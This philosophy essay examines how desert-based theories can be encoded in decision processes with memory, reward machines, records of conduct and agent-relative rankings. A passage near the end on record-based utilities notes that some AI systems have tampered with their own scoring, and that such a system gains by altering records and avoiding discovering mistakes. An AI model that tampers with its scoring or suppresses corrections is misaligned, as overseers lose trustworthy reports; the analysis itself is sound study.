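*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) studies decision processes in which the reward can depend on the whole history. In its example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it beforehand. A state in which coffee has just arrived looks the same whether or not anyone asked for it. A policy for such a problem may need a separate choice for every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

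*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman 2020) describes an agent that learns by trial and error but ignores the dependence of rewards on past events. Depending on how often people ask for coffee and how large the penalty is for making it, the agent may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of the requests. This is the same failure as giving Ann 7.4 units every year.

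### Adding a memory

The remedy is to record the relevant past conduct in the current state. This takes three steps for Ann and Ben.

1. Choose a memory, which is a set of possible entries. Here there are three: blank, A (Ann worked and Ben cheated) and B (Ben worked and Ann cheated).
2. Choose an update rule f, which gives the next entry from the current one and whatever happens in the present step: m′ = f(m, s, a, s′). The entry starts as blank, changes to A or B during the year according to who works, and then stays the same.
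3. Make the reward depend on the memory as well as the state. If Ann gets x of the ten units and Ben gets the rest, the simplest fit formula gives a reward of 10 − 2|x − 8| when the entry is A and 10 − 2|x − 2| when it is B.

The augmented state is the pair (s, m). From (s, m), action a leads to (s′, m′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if m′ is the entry that the update rule gives, and with probability 0 otherwise. The two inequalities no longer conflict, because the utility of giving Ann 8 units depends on whether the entry is A or B.

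Bacchus and colleagues prove that solving the augmented problem also solves the original one. For a fixed starting state, each history in the original problem matches exactly one history in the augmented problem, with the same probability and rewards. Any policy for the augmented problem therefore has the same expected value when followed in the original, and the best policy for one is the best for the other. The decision-maker can keep the memory up to date just by observing the ordinary states as they occur.

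The last point is also a restriction. A decision-maker who arrives after the year is over can't fill in the entry, because by stipulation the present state contains no trace of what happened.

An update rule also fails if nobody observes the cheating. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses the condition that the current observation, memory entry and action together predict the next observation and reward as well as the entire history would. If Ben's cheating is discovered a year later, an entry recording that he worked does not meet this condition, because earlier clues may help to predict the discovery.

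### From temporal logic to reward machines

Bacchus and colleagues developed an algorithm that builds the memory automatically. A designer attaches rewards to sentences in a logic with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since", for example "Ann now gets 8 units, and she once worked". For each sentence, the algorithm calculates what must have been true one step earlier for the sentence to be true now, and repeats this until it has every fact about the past that could affect the reward. It then labels each state with those facts.

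Their example gives a reward at any moment when Q is true and P was true two steps earlier. Since P and Q can each be true or false, there are four ordinary states. Tracking the reward takes 12 augmented states, rather than the 16 needed to record in every state whether P was true one step ago and two steps ago. When Q is false there is no reward now, so those states don't need to record whether P was true two steps ago.

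The memory needed depends more on the reward rule than on the length of the past. Recording whether something ever happened takes one bit, however long the history. But Bacchus and colleagues show that a reward for P having been true exactly n steps ago requires 2ⁿ labels, because whether P held at each of the last n steps will eventually affect a reward.

Rules about conduct also differ in how much memory they need. Suppose the decision-maker classifies each month of Ann's work as honest or dishonest. If one dishonest month counts against her forever and further ones make no difference, the memory needs two possible values. If her desert depends on whether any of the last 12 months was dishonest, it needs 13, to record how long ago the latest one was. If her desert depends on how many of the last 12 months were dishonest, it needs 2¹², or 4,096, because each month drops out of the count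 at a different time. Rules that let old misconduct expire can therefore need far more memory than rules that never do.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a more direct way to specify such rewards. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, and a rule for moving between internal states when certain events occur. Each internal state has its own reward function for the ordinary problem. In one of their examples, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine changes internal state when the robot picks up coffee, and delivery then earns a reward of 1. If the robot breaks a decoration, the task ends with no reward. The internal state combines with the ordinary state to give an ordinary Markov decision process, as the memory does for Ann and Ben.

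A reward machine also makes learning faster, because the agent can use one experience to work out the reward it would have received from every internal state of the machine. If the agent gives Ann 8 units after she has worked, it can calculate that the same division would have scored −2 had she cheated, and learn from both cases.

The machine is not always specified. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, and Gaon and Brafman give methods for inferring it from examples of histories and their rewards.

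Another approach is to train a neural network with its own memory, but what the network learns to retain depends on the reward. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested several kinds of network on a task that requires finding an invisible path and remembering it. One network, RetNet, succeeded in 16 per cent of test episodes when rewarded only for success. Adding small rewards for progress along the path raised this to 75 per cent, while equally frequent rewards for something irrelevant lowered it to 7 per cent.

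### When two pasts can share an entry

A good memory distinguishes two sequences of past events only if the difference can affect later rewards. Gaon and Brafman use a standard test for this from automata theory when learning reward machines. Two sequences are equivalent if, whenever the same events follow both, either both end in a reward or neither does.

Desert needs a version of the test for values that come in degrees. The following one adapts the idea from automata and is not something Gaon and Brafman propose. Take two pasts, h and h′, that end in the same present state. They can share a memory entry if, for any two continuations c and c′,

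V(h, c) − V(h, c′) = V(h′, c) − V(h′, c′),

where V(h, c) is the value of the complete history that consists of h followed by c. In words, any two continuations must compare in the same way, and by the same amount, after either past.

Two pasts may need separate entries in the state even if the continuations rank in the same order after both. Suppose Ann deserves 8 units after one past and 6 after another. On the simplest fit formula, giving her 8 units is better than giving her 4, and giving her 4 is better than giving her nothing, after either past. But suppose the choice is between a certain 4 units and a gamble that gives her 8 units with probability 0.55 and otherwise nothing. If she deserves 8, the certain 4 units are worth 0 and the gamble 0.8. If she deserves 6, the certain 4 units are worth 2 and the gamble 0.6. A decision-maker who stored both pasts under one entry would get one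 of these choices wrong.

On a noncomparative theory that adds up everyone's scores, the test allows the decision-maker to delete the record of the colleague who left in March if nothing can now change what she receives or deserves. Her score may be 6 if she worked and −1 if she cheated, but either way it adds the same amount to every option. If comparative desert matters and she is still relevant to the comparison, the record has to stay.

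If desert covers whole lives, the memory must also include past welfare. Two pasts in which Ann did the same work fail the test if she has already received 6 units of welfare in one and none in the other.

### Tallies

An obvious way to record conduct is to keep a running total that goes up by one for each good deed and down by one for each bad deed. This total omits much, such as who was harmed, but a reward machine can't always keep even this simple record. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine can't express a reward that depends on how many times the process has reached some state.

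Suppose a machine has N internal states, and Ann deserves one unit for each good deed. Consider the N + 1 pasts in which she has done 0, 1, 2, ..., N good deeds. There are more pasts than internal states, so at least two of them, with i and j deeds, must leave the machine in the same internal state. From then on it gives the same rewards after both. But as a matter of desert, giving her i units is better than giving her j after i deeds, and worse after j deeds. This is the original contradiction again, with the machine's internal state in place of the present state.

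We can avoid the contradiction by capping the tally. A tally that runs from −10 to 10 has 21 possible values, so a machine that keeps separate tallies for five people needs 21⁵, or 4,084,101, internal states. If the ordinary problem has a thousand states, the augmented one has about 4 billion.

Capping also distorts the record. Suppose Ann does 15 good deeds and then 5 bad ones. Her tally rises to 10, stops there, and falls to 5. If she does the bad deeds first, it falls to −5 and then rises to 10. The uncapped tally is 10 either way. The cap therefore unintentionally makes desert depend on the order of the deeds. It also limits how much good deeds can add to what someone deserves, a kind of cutoff that Malcai and Segev found arbitrary.

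A computer can store five capped tallies in 22 bits, and an uncapped tally needs only a little more space as it grows. The number of augmented states is a problem for methods that treat each one as a separate case, as reward machines and the simplest planning algorithms do. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave machines with an external memory to future work. A method that treats the tally as a number can assume that similar tallies call for similar treatment, so it doesn't have to learn 4 million cases one at a time.

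### Why enough memory makes the claim empty

The largest possible memory is the history itself. The update rule appends each new state and action, so any reward that depends on the past becomes a reward that depends on the augmented state. But then the claim that someone maximizes a utility over states no longer rules out any behavior.

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* shows that any deterministic policy, meaning one that always chooses the same action after the same history, maximizes the total of some function U of histories and actions. Define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy gives 1 at every step, which is the maximum, and departing from it lowers the total by at least 1.

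An allocator that gives all ten units to Ann on odd-numbered days and to Ben on even-numbered days maximizes some utility over states that include the past. So does one that always gives the larger share to whoever cheated. If all we know about an allocator is that it maximizes such a utility, we don't know whether it respects desert.

Shah was responding to people who had argued that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. They cited theorems showing that any agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it maximizes expected utility. These theorems don't specify whether the agent's preferences are over momentary states or whole histories, and if histories are allowed, any pattern of behaviour is compatible with them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that such arguments still imply some pressure on AI systems to pursue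 goals. Even if she is right, this is pressure to have some goal, not specifically the goal of giving Ann what she deserves.

The construction works without the whole history. If a policy depends only on the present state and one bit of memory, we can define a utility on those two things that assigns 1 to following it. A smaller memory restricts the possible policies, because it excludes any that depend on something it leaves out. The memory with entries A and B excludes the allocator who decides by the date, unless the date is part of the ordinary state, but it doesn't exclude the one who favours cheats.

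Feldman's theory isn't empty in this way, even though he assigns value to whole worlds. In his theory, the past can affect the value of an outcome only through what people deserve, and his principles determine the direction of that effect.

### What rewards cannot express when the state is fixed

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with the state fixed, a designer cannot convey some tasks to an agent using only rewards that depend on states and actions, and not on history. In one version of the result, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one.

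*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives examples of tasks that no reward based only on the current state and action can express. In one, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. A moral version of the second example has Ann and Ben, who are equally deserving, ask for an extension on successive days. The decision-maker may grant both requests or refuse both, but must not treat them differently. Let g₁ and r₁ be the rewards for granting and refusing Ann's request, and g₂ and r₂ the rewards for Ben's. Then g₁ + g₂ and r₁ + r₂ must each be greater than both g₁ + r₂ and r₁ + g₂. This is impossible, because (g₁ + g₂) + (r₁ + r₂) is the same sum as (g₁ + r₂) + (r₁ + g₂). If the state also records whether Ann's request was granted, which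 takes one bit, the reward can depend on whether Ben is treated the same way.

Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small problems, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, rewards could express only some of these sets, and that share tended to fall as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if there is one and otherwise reports that there is none.

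The original division of ten units is harder than these cases. In these, an agent with no memory can act acceptably by always moving left or granting every request, so the only problem is to find a reward that favours exactly the acceptable policies. But no policy that depends only on the present state gives 8 units to whoever worked, so in the division the agent needs a memory of who worked both to act correctly and to get the right reward.

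With a fixed state, some reasonable requirements cannot be expressed by any reward, but with unlimited memory, every pattern of deterministic behaviour can be expressed by some reward. Someone who adds the past to the state needs a principled reason to include some facts and leave out others.

### Broome's restriction

John Broome discusses a similar problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences seem to go in a circle, which is a standard example of irrationality. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains are different outcomes, so there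 is no circle.

If we always accept replies like this, nobody's preferences ever count as circular, and the requirement to avoid circular preferences rules nothing out. Broome proposes that we count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. Maurice's distinction is then legitimate if cowardice is a reason against staying at home, but it would not be if he had said that the outcomes differ because he turned down Rome on a Tuesday.

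For desert, the question is whether the difference between giving Ann 8 units after she worked and giving her 8 units after she cheated justifies a preference. Anyone who accepts a desert-adjusted axiology will say it does, since the theory implies that one is better. The same test excludes the allocator based on the calendar, because whether a day is odd or even doesn't justify preferring that Ann rather than Ben get ten units.

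Nobody ever chooses between the two outcomes that the record of conduct distinguishes. By the time the decision-maker divides the units, Ann has either worked or cheated, and every option shares that past. One might object to the record on this ground, but the same is true of Maurice, who never chooses between staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains. The preference about Ann also makes sense without such a choice. If someone had fixed her share at 8 units before the year began, we could still hope that she would be the one who worked.

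The test can't persuade anyone who doubts that desert matters. A total utilitarian will say that the two outcomes contain the same welfare, apart from any effects of the cheating, so there is no reason to prefer either. On this view, the record of who cheated is no more relevant than the date, and there is nothing wrong with a utility function that depends only on the present. So the test shows that people who already value desert can legitimately add conduct to the state, but it gives them no independent argument for doing so.

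The test also admits the allocator that gives the larger share to whoever cheated, since that allocator uses the same memory, with entries A and B, and distinguishes the same outcomes. We can exclude it by requiring that the difference between outcomes justify the direction of its preference, and not just that some difference justify having a preference. But to apply that requirement, we have to know that honest work makes Ann deserve more and cheating makes her deserve less, which we can't learn from the memory or the test.

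## What a record of conduct has to contain

The entries A and B were enough for Ann and Ben because their case allows only two pasts, and we stipulated what each past makes them deserve. Actual pasts differ in many more ways. *On being deserving* (McLeod 1995) lists eight kinds of desert base: effort, achievement, worth, being a person, need, what someone has received or will receive, suffering, and entitlement. A description of the present state can already include need, because need is a fact about the present, but past effort may leave no trace unless somebody records it.

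The most compact record would be one number per person, their desert level, which rises or falls whenever something relevant happens. This passes the test for when two pasts can share an entry only if two people with the same number are interchangeable now and remain so whatever happens next. A number can be enough to divide ten units today but omit information needed to calculate tomorrow's number.

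### Good and bad deeds in one total

Saul Smilansky, reviewing Kagan's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects to adding up a person's virtue and vice. Someone who is sometimes seriously vicious and sometimes unusually virtuous can end up with the same peak, or deserved level of well-being, as a bland person who is little of either. Suppose Vera would deserve 60 units for her good deeds alone and −58 for her bad deeds alone, while Walter would deserve 3 and −1. If we simply add these figures, both deserve 2.

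Kagan adds virtue and vice together, and he could say that the total is all we need for dividing welfare. But people usually respond separately to the good and bad acts in a life like Vera's. If she rescues a child from a fire and later robs a shop, the town gives her a medal and the court sends her to prison. Few people would think it just as good to do neither, though courts do sometimes reduce a sentence for good character.

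Smilansky also doubts that there is a combined sum. If a person has been particularly cruel to someone, later generosity to the victim may never completely make up for it, and generosity to other people would do even less. So how much a good deed offsets depends on whom it benefits.

McLeod's theory raises a different problem. It weighs a person's desert bases against each other, and the weights vary with the circumstances. If a runner trains with dedication and loses narrowly, her effort may outweigh the loss, so that she deserves the prize, but it may not if she trains less and loses badly. McLeod also allows that having had abusive parents can reduce the punishment a criminal deserves. Suppose we learn that Vera and Walter both had abusive parents, and that this halves the weight of their bad deeds. Vera's desert level rises from 2 to 31, while Walter's rises only from 2 to 2.5.

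A record for a theory like this needs at least separate totals for good and bad deeds. If new facts can change the weight of particular deeds, the record has to list the individual deeds.

### Who did what to whom

McLeod's example of a fully specified desert claim is that Aaron Burr deserves to have Alexander Hamilton apologise to him at noon on 1 January 1800. An apology from Hamilton's brother, or from Hamilton a year later, would not be what Burr deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes the time when someone deserves a thing from the time when they should get it. A taxpayer who has overpaid may deserve, throughout March, to get a refund on 1 April.

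Suppose some of the work that Ben passed off as his own was Ann's. Ann then deserves an apology from Ben, which the decision-maker can't provide out of the ten units. An axiology that counts only welfare would value the apology no more than an extra unit from the decision-maker that left Ann equally well-off. Anyone who thinks the apology would be better, as a matter of desert, needs to know that Ben wronged Ann as well as her desert level.

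The record then has an entry for each ordered pair of people, since what Ben owes Ann is different from what Ann owes Ben. For five people, that makes 20 entries instead of 5, and for a thousand workers, 999,000 instead of 1,000. Most would be blank, so the record is easy to store. But an algorithm that treats every combination of entries as a separate case would have too many cases to process.

A decision-maker can delete some entries even though the desert remains. McLeod holds that a person can still deserve an apology from someone who has died. No available option will produce that apology, so the decision-maker can delete the entry unless something else, such as an apology from the dead person's family, would partly make up for the missing one.

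### Harm that people didn't bring on themselves

Some philosophers hold that people can deserve things only on the basis of facts for which they are responsible, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Responsibility Principle. It would explain why an innocent man doesn't deserve punishment even if punishing him would have good consequences. But it conflicts with Feldman's case of the diners who ate spoiled food, and with McLeod's example of a child who falls painfully ill through no fault of his own and deserves his parents' care and sympathy.

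Someone is responsible for the harm in the restaurant case, but there may be nobody responsible for the child's illness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smilansky's solution, which relies on what he calls negative responsibility. Someone can deserve help because a misfortune she isn't responsible for has taken her below a certain baseline. One could also hold that justice requires compensating the diners, but that this isn't strictly a matter of desert.

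We may be able to account for compensation without recording the harm. In an example from *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, a woman deserves 30 units and would have received them, but an unjust injury leaves her with 10. According to the paper, she deserves 20 units in compensation, because people can deserve compensation for harms they weren't responsible for. This is the difference between what she deserves and what she has, so those two amounts are enough to calculate it.

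This doesn't cover a diner who already had more than he deserved. If he deserves 30, has 40 and loses 5 because of the food, he still has too much, so the gap between what he has and what he deserves gives no reason to compensate him. Yet it seems the restaurant should pay him. Perhaps he has only a legal right to the money. Anyone who thinks he also deserves it needs a record of what happened to him and who caused it, as well as what he did.

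The idea of responsibility can also make a record much longer. Rawls pointed out that people's efforts depend on natural gifts, advantages of position and luck. In *How to Deserve*, Schmidtz (2002) finds this compelling in a way, but opposes the conclusion that people deserve nothing. Schmidtz (2008) describes a sweeping version of this scepticism, which holds that we can't deserve anything unless we also deserve everything about the world that lies behind our efforts, including its history. A record that met this condition would have to explain how Ann became capable of hard work, then what explains that, and so on. If Schmidtz is right to reject the condition, the record can start with the year's work.

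### Settling the account

Suppose the firm divides ten units every year and records only that Ben once cheated. If each new decision-maker gives him 2 units instead of 5, he loses 3 units a year for the rest of his career for one year's conduct. We stipulated that Ben deserves 2 units in only one division, and a decision-maker can't know that this division has already happened unless the record includes it. Rewards need to be recorded too, since Ann shouldn't get a new bonus every year for the same work.

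If the formula covers whole lives, Ben's receipt automatically includes the penalty, but it also includes every other loss he suffers. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* accepts this, claiming that if a criminal escapes punishment but suffers as much as he deserves in a car accident, this is as good, as far as desert goes, as if a court had punished him. On this view, a running total of welfare is enough. If we think instead that Ben still deserves the penalty after losing 3 units to a burst pipe, we need to record why he lost them.

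If forgiveness affects what a wrongdoer deserves, it can't do so through a running total of welfare, because Ann can forgive Ben without changing how well off either of them is. Smilansky says that we need our victims' forgiveness in large part because we may never be able to make up for what we did to them. Ann's forgiveness would presumably affect only the part of what Ben deserves that comes from wronging her.

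Suppose Ben would have deserved 8 units for a year of honest work, but copying from Ann takes off 4 and copying from another colleague, Priya, takes off 2, so he deserves 2. If forgiveness restores what the wrong took off, Ann's forgiveness raises him to 6. Had he copied less from Ann and more from Priya, so that the deductions were 2 for Ann and 4 for Priya, he would still have started at 2, but Ann's forgiveness would have raised him only to 4.

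Forgiveness may not change what people deserve. On one view, forgiving a thief means giving up one's resentment toward him, but he deserves the same sentence as before. In that case Ben stays at 2, and the forgiveness belongs in the entry for him and Ann, where it may affect whether he still owes her an apology. Repentance raises a similar question, except that Ben can repent without anyone's cooperation. If it reduces the penalty he deserves, it presumably does so only for the wrongs he repents of. A record that allows for either possibility has to keep a separate entry for each wrong, along with any penalty Ben has already received for it.

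### A single act or a whole life

Kagan describes a "whole life" view, on which what someone deserves depends on how virtuous or vicious they are over their whole life, and whether they get it depends on their welfare over their whole life. Kaiserman, in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, points out that time drops out of this view entirely. It doesn't matter when Ben pays for his cheating, provided that the totals match in the end, so the record needs only his conduct and his welfare to date, without any dates. (Tomlin (2015), in *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?*, says that Kagan endorses this view, but according to Smilansky he doesn't commit himself on the time frame.)

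Others think delay is bad in itself. In Tomlin's example, two people commit a crime together. One is punished immediately, and the other, Mattie, gets the same punishment ten years later. Someone who cares only that justice is done in the end will find the two cases equally satisfactory, but someone who thinks an injustice lasts until the crime is punished will say Mattie's case is worse, because it includes ten years of injustice.

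The record doesn't need to include the date of Mattie's crime if each year of delay is equally bad. The years that have already passed then add the same loss to every option, so a judge needs to know only that Mattie still deserves a punishment. Dates matter if the loss from each further year changes over time, or if old crimes eventually stop counting.

*Explaining the Geometry of Desert* adds that desert depends on what a person values as well as what they do, so on its view the record must contain both. It describes two equally vicious criminals, one who telephones an order to kill an innocent person and another who would like to do the same but suspects that the FBI is listening. The first deserves a punishment that the second doesn't. A record of character alone would miss this difference, and a record of deeds alone would not distinguish the second criminal from someone who never wanted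 anybody dead. If desert depended only on character, there would be no need to record the past, because character is a present fact and past conduct is only evidence of it.

### Conduct that hasn't happened yet

Kaiserman gives a precise version of the usual view that desert doesn't depend on the future. If someone deserves something because of what they did or suffered, they can't have deserved it before they did or suffered that. This suits a record of past conduct, because if the principle is true, whatever makes someone deserve something can be recorded by the time they deserve it.

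Much of the debate over this principle is about pre-punishment, punishing someone for a crime before they commit it. Christopher New defended it in 1992 with the case of Algy, an eccentric driver who is certain to break the speed limit tomorrow and whom the police won't be able to punish afterwards. In Kaiserman's version, the sheriff knows all this and jails Algy for a night, and Algy speeds the next morning. The sheriff isn't trying to prevent the offence, since he knows he would fail.

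The obvious objection is that Algy is innocent when he goes to jail. New replies that this depends on what "innocent" means. If an innocent person is someone who has never committed the offence and never will, Algy isn't innocent. If the word means only that he hasn't committed the offence yet, the objection assumes that future offences don't count, which is what it has to prove.

A better objection, from Smilansky, is that Algy still has a "window of moral opportunity" in which he can choose not to speed, and punishing him now fails to respect this. New replies that if we really know what Algy will do, waiting is an empty gesture. Kaiserman adds that if Algy had a time machine, he could go back and prevent his past offences, but punishing him for them still wouldn't be wrong if we knew he would never use it. Kaiserman concludes that pre-punishment isn't wrong in principle, though the conditions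 that would justify it are unlikely ever to arise.

Feldman offers examples that don't involve punishment. A soldier volunteers for a suicide mission, and his comrades honour him before he leaves. One might say that he deserves the honour because he has already volunteered. But if he backs out at the last minute, many people would feel that he never deserved it, even if he was sincere when he volunteered. Similarly, if a security guard apologises before searching someone's bag and then decides not to search it, the apology seems unnecessary. In an example McLeod reports, a charity gives terminally ill children special trips, and many people feel that the children deserve them because of what they are going to suffer.

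Schmidtz extends the idea to opportunities, arguing that a person can come to deserve one by what she does with it afterwards. If Ann gets a training place for which several people were equally qualified, she may have done nothing yet to deserve it over the others, but she can come to deserve it by using it well.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Celello to forward-looking views of desert. When someone deserves something, Celello argues, a fact about them at that time must ground it, and a future fact is a metaphysically dubious candidate. The soldier already has the property of being about to go on the mission, but Celello could reply that this is just the future event under another description. The objection counts against saying that Ann already deserves the place on the day she gets it, but not against saying that she deserves it a year later, when the facts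 about her include a year of making good use of it.

A record can't contain a desert base that lies in the future, but it can contain the allocation, which can be scored later. Suppose the record shows that Ann got the training place in January. In December, the allocation scores 10 if she has used the place well and −2 if she has wasted it. If there is a 90 per cent chance that she will use it well, giving her the place has an expected score of 8.8. For a candidate with a 60 per cent chance, the expected score is 5.2. The decision-maker needs forecasts to choose between them, but the final score depends only on what has happened by December. The same method works for the soldier, whose honour is scored when he either goes or backs out.

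The record could also include pre-punishment. Tomlin distinguishes the view that a future offender already deserves punishment from the view that he deserves it only once he commits the crime, so that any earlier punishment counts in advance toward what he will deserve. On the second view, the record needs an entry for the night Algy has already spent in jail. Without it, a sheriff who caught him speeding the next day would jail him again.

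Smilansky's worry about opportunity is stronger for training places than for speeding. Algy can still obey the speed limit the morning after his night in jail. But a candidate who is refused a place because of a mistaken forecast has no chance to prove it wrong, so the record will never contain evidence of the mistake.

### The deed and the record of it

Napoletano (2022), in *Desert Is a Dyadic Relation*, argues that philosophers have misunderstood the formula "S deserves M in virtue of B". He holds that desert relates only the person and the thing deserved, and that the base is a separate fact that explains why the relation holds. If the base were part of the fact it explains, a further base would have to explain this larger fact, and so on without end. On this account, Ann's deserving 8 units and her having worked all year are separate facts. A file recording her work is distinct from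 both, and someone with access to it can edit it without changing either fact.

The decision problems with a memory described earlier exclude this. Their memory changes only by the update rule, so the entry is A exactly when Ann worked. But an actual record is part of the world, and actions can affect it.

Suppose Ann and Ben each get 5 units, although Ann deserves 8 and Ben deserves 2. On the squared-gap formula with c = 0.1, each contributes 5 − 0.1 × 3² = 4.1, for a total of 8.2. Someone then changes the record so that each is listed as deserving 5. If the utility takes desert levels from the record, the total rises to 10. If it depends on what Ann and Ben actually did, the total is still 8.2.

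A decision-maker whose utility depends on the record gains 1.8 by altering it, and some AI systems have tampered with their own scoring in a similar way. The case resembles Tadros's example of corrupting a saint to bring her to her peak, the level of welfare she deserves, except that corrupting her would change what she deserves and altering the record would not.

Such a decision-maker also has a reason not to look for mistakes. If the record wrongly lists Ann and Ben as deserving 5 each, finding out that Ann did the work and Ben cheated would lower the score from 10 to 8.2. If the utility depends instead on the deed, the record is valuable as evidence, and a false entry can only mislead the decision-maker. In the earlier case where the two pasts were equally likely, erasing the only evidence of who worked would lower the best expected score by 6.

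A utility that depends on the record is much easier to build than one that depends on the deed, because a program can only calculate from the data it has. For the utility to depend on the deed, the program also needs a model of how its data came about, so that it predicts that altering the record would not change the past.

A single number is especially poor evidence. Napoletano points out that someone can believe on an expert's word that a person deserves something, without knowing why. A decision-maker that has only the number 8 for Ann is always in this position. If the record instead lists twelve reports that she handed in and her supervisor read, someone can ask the supervisor about them. A trustworthy record therefore has to include the deeds behind each number, the evidence for them, and a history of who changed each entry and when.

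### Where one number is enough

One number per person is often enough to score a single division. Feldman's multipliers need only d to adjust what a person receives, and the fit formulas and Kagan's noncomparative graphs need only d and p. Kagan's version of comparative desert needs the same numbers for everyone who is relevant, and nothing more if people with the same desert level have mountains of the same shape.

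Keeping the number up to date is harder. One number for conduct and another for lifetime welfare are enough if good and bad deeds have fixed weights and add up regardless of whom they affected. The source of a person's welfare or suffering must also not matter, and later events must not change the weight of one deed without changing the others. The whole-life view can meet these conditions. Feldman's theory probably can't, because his desert bases include rights and legitimate claims, many of which are held against particular people and end when those people honour them. On a theory like his, someone has to record the individual deeds and claims, and recalculate each person's desert level from them whenever there is something to divide.

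## Whether a ranking of outcomes can carry a reason from the past

Suppose the decision-maker has a complete and true record, which lists every deed, whom it affected, and what each person has already received because of it. The decision-maker ranks outcomes by one of the desert formulas and gives Ann her 8 units. One can still argue that this leaves something out:

1. When a person deserves something for what she did, her deed gives others a reason to respond to her, for instance by thanking or rewarding her.
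2. A ranking of outcomes gives a decision-maker reasons only to bring about higher-ranked outcomes.
3. So a decision-maker guided by a ranking doesn't respond to Ann. It pursues matches between conduct and reward, and she is one of the places where it can produce a match.

Reasons to respond to what someone has done are backward-looking. Whether a ranking of outcomes preserves them depends on whether we want it to lead to the same choices, give the same explanation of why those choices are right, or leave the decision-maker with the same attitude to Ann. A ranking can do one of these without another. For example, a manager who despises Ann might still pay her exactly what she deserves.

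### What a deed calls for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desert describes a view of Feinberg's that supports the claim about responding. He held that people basically deserve only responsive attitudes, such as approval or disapproval. They deserve grades, prizes and penalties derivatively, as fitting expressions of those attitudes. On this view, Ann basically deserves appreciation for her year's work, and the 8 units express it. If she won 8 units in a raffle, she would have the welfare without the appreciation.

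Some of the earlier examples don't fit this view. The person who deserves good luck after a run of misfortune would get it by winning a raffle. Perhaps onlookers should feel compassion for the sick child who deserves care, but they would be responding to the child's need rather than to anything the child did. A ranking seems to omit nothing in these cases, so the argument applies only to gratitude, reward, punishment, apology and the like.

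Gratitude is the clearest example. Suppose Ruth once paid for an operation that saved Omar's life. Years later she needs help worth 5 units to her, and she deserves it because of what she did. Omar could help, and so could a stranger who has never heard of her. If the value of an outcome depends only on people's welfare and desert, it makes no difference who helps when the burden would be the same for both. If the burden would be slightly smaller for the stranger, it is better that the stranger helps. Yet Omar seems to have a reason to help Ruth that the stranger lacks.

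We can fix the ranking by recording who did what for whom and ranking outcomes higher if Omar is the one who helps. The idea of an outcome allows this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to count everything that would be the case if someone performed an act, including the act itself, as part of the act's outcome.

But the repair isn't enough. Suppose Omar could spend the afternoon either helping Ruth or persuading two other people to help their own benefactors, to whom they owe just as much. If each repayment adds the same value, then judging by outcomes he should persuade them, but most people would think he should help Ruth.

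### One injustice to prevent two

The problem is worse when the alternative is to wrong someone. Suppose Clara decides what Ann receives, and Dev decides what two workers in another office receive. Each of the three workers deserves 8 units. Dev will give each of his workers only 2 units and waste the rest unless Clara does the same to Ann.

On the simplest fit formula, a worker who deserves 8 contributes 8 if she gets 8 and −4 if she gets 2. If Clara treats Ann justly, the total is 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. If she wrongs Ann, it is −4 + 8 + 8 = 12. So the best outcome is the one in which Clara wrongs Ann. Any formula gives the same result if it adds up people's scores and lowers the total equally for equal injustices, because two injustices then lower the total more than one does.

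Cooley (2000), in *Readjusting Utility for Justice*, accepts that Feldman's adjusted theory may avoid the exact counterexamples in which other forms of utilitarianism require gross injustices, but argues that it is still open to modified versions of them. Clara's choice is one such version, and the surgeon with enough patients to save is another. If Cooley is right, Feldman's ranking fails to preserve even the choices that desert seems to require.

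Feldman could reply that Dev's workers deserve their units as much as Ann deserves hers, and that Clara would have trouble explaining to them why she let two people suffer an injustice instead of one. This reply has some force, especially if the numbers are large. But Clara wouldn't be the one wronging Dev's workers, and Ann could fairly complain that Clara had treated her year of work only as something to trade.

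### Rankings relative to the agent

Another response is to let Clara's ranking differ from other people's. Consequentializing means restating a theory of duty as a ranking of outcomes. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) does this by taking whatever the theory counts as relevant to whether an act is right and counting it as relevant to how the outcomes rank. He argues that this works for any plausible theory.

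In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. From a bystander's point of view, two broken promises are worse than one. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs. Likewise, Omar can rank his own repayment of Ruth above two repayments by other people.

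For Clara, we can subtract an extra amount W from an outcome's score for each injustice she commits. Wronging Ann then scores 12 − W and treating her justly scores 0, so Clara should treat Ann justly if W is greater than 12. If Dev were threatening a hundred workers, W would have to be greater than 1,188. Some people think Clara must not wrong Ann however many workers Dev threatens, and no finite W gives that result. Jamie Dreier, another defender of consequentializing, allows for absolute prohibitions by giving violations a negative weight that takes priority over everything else.

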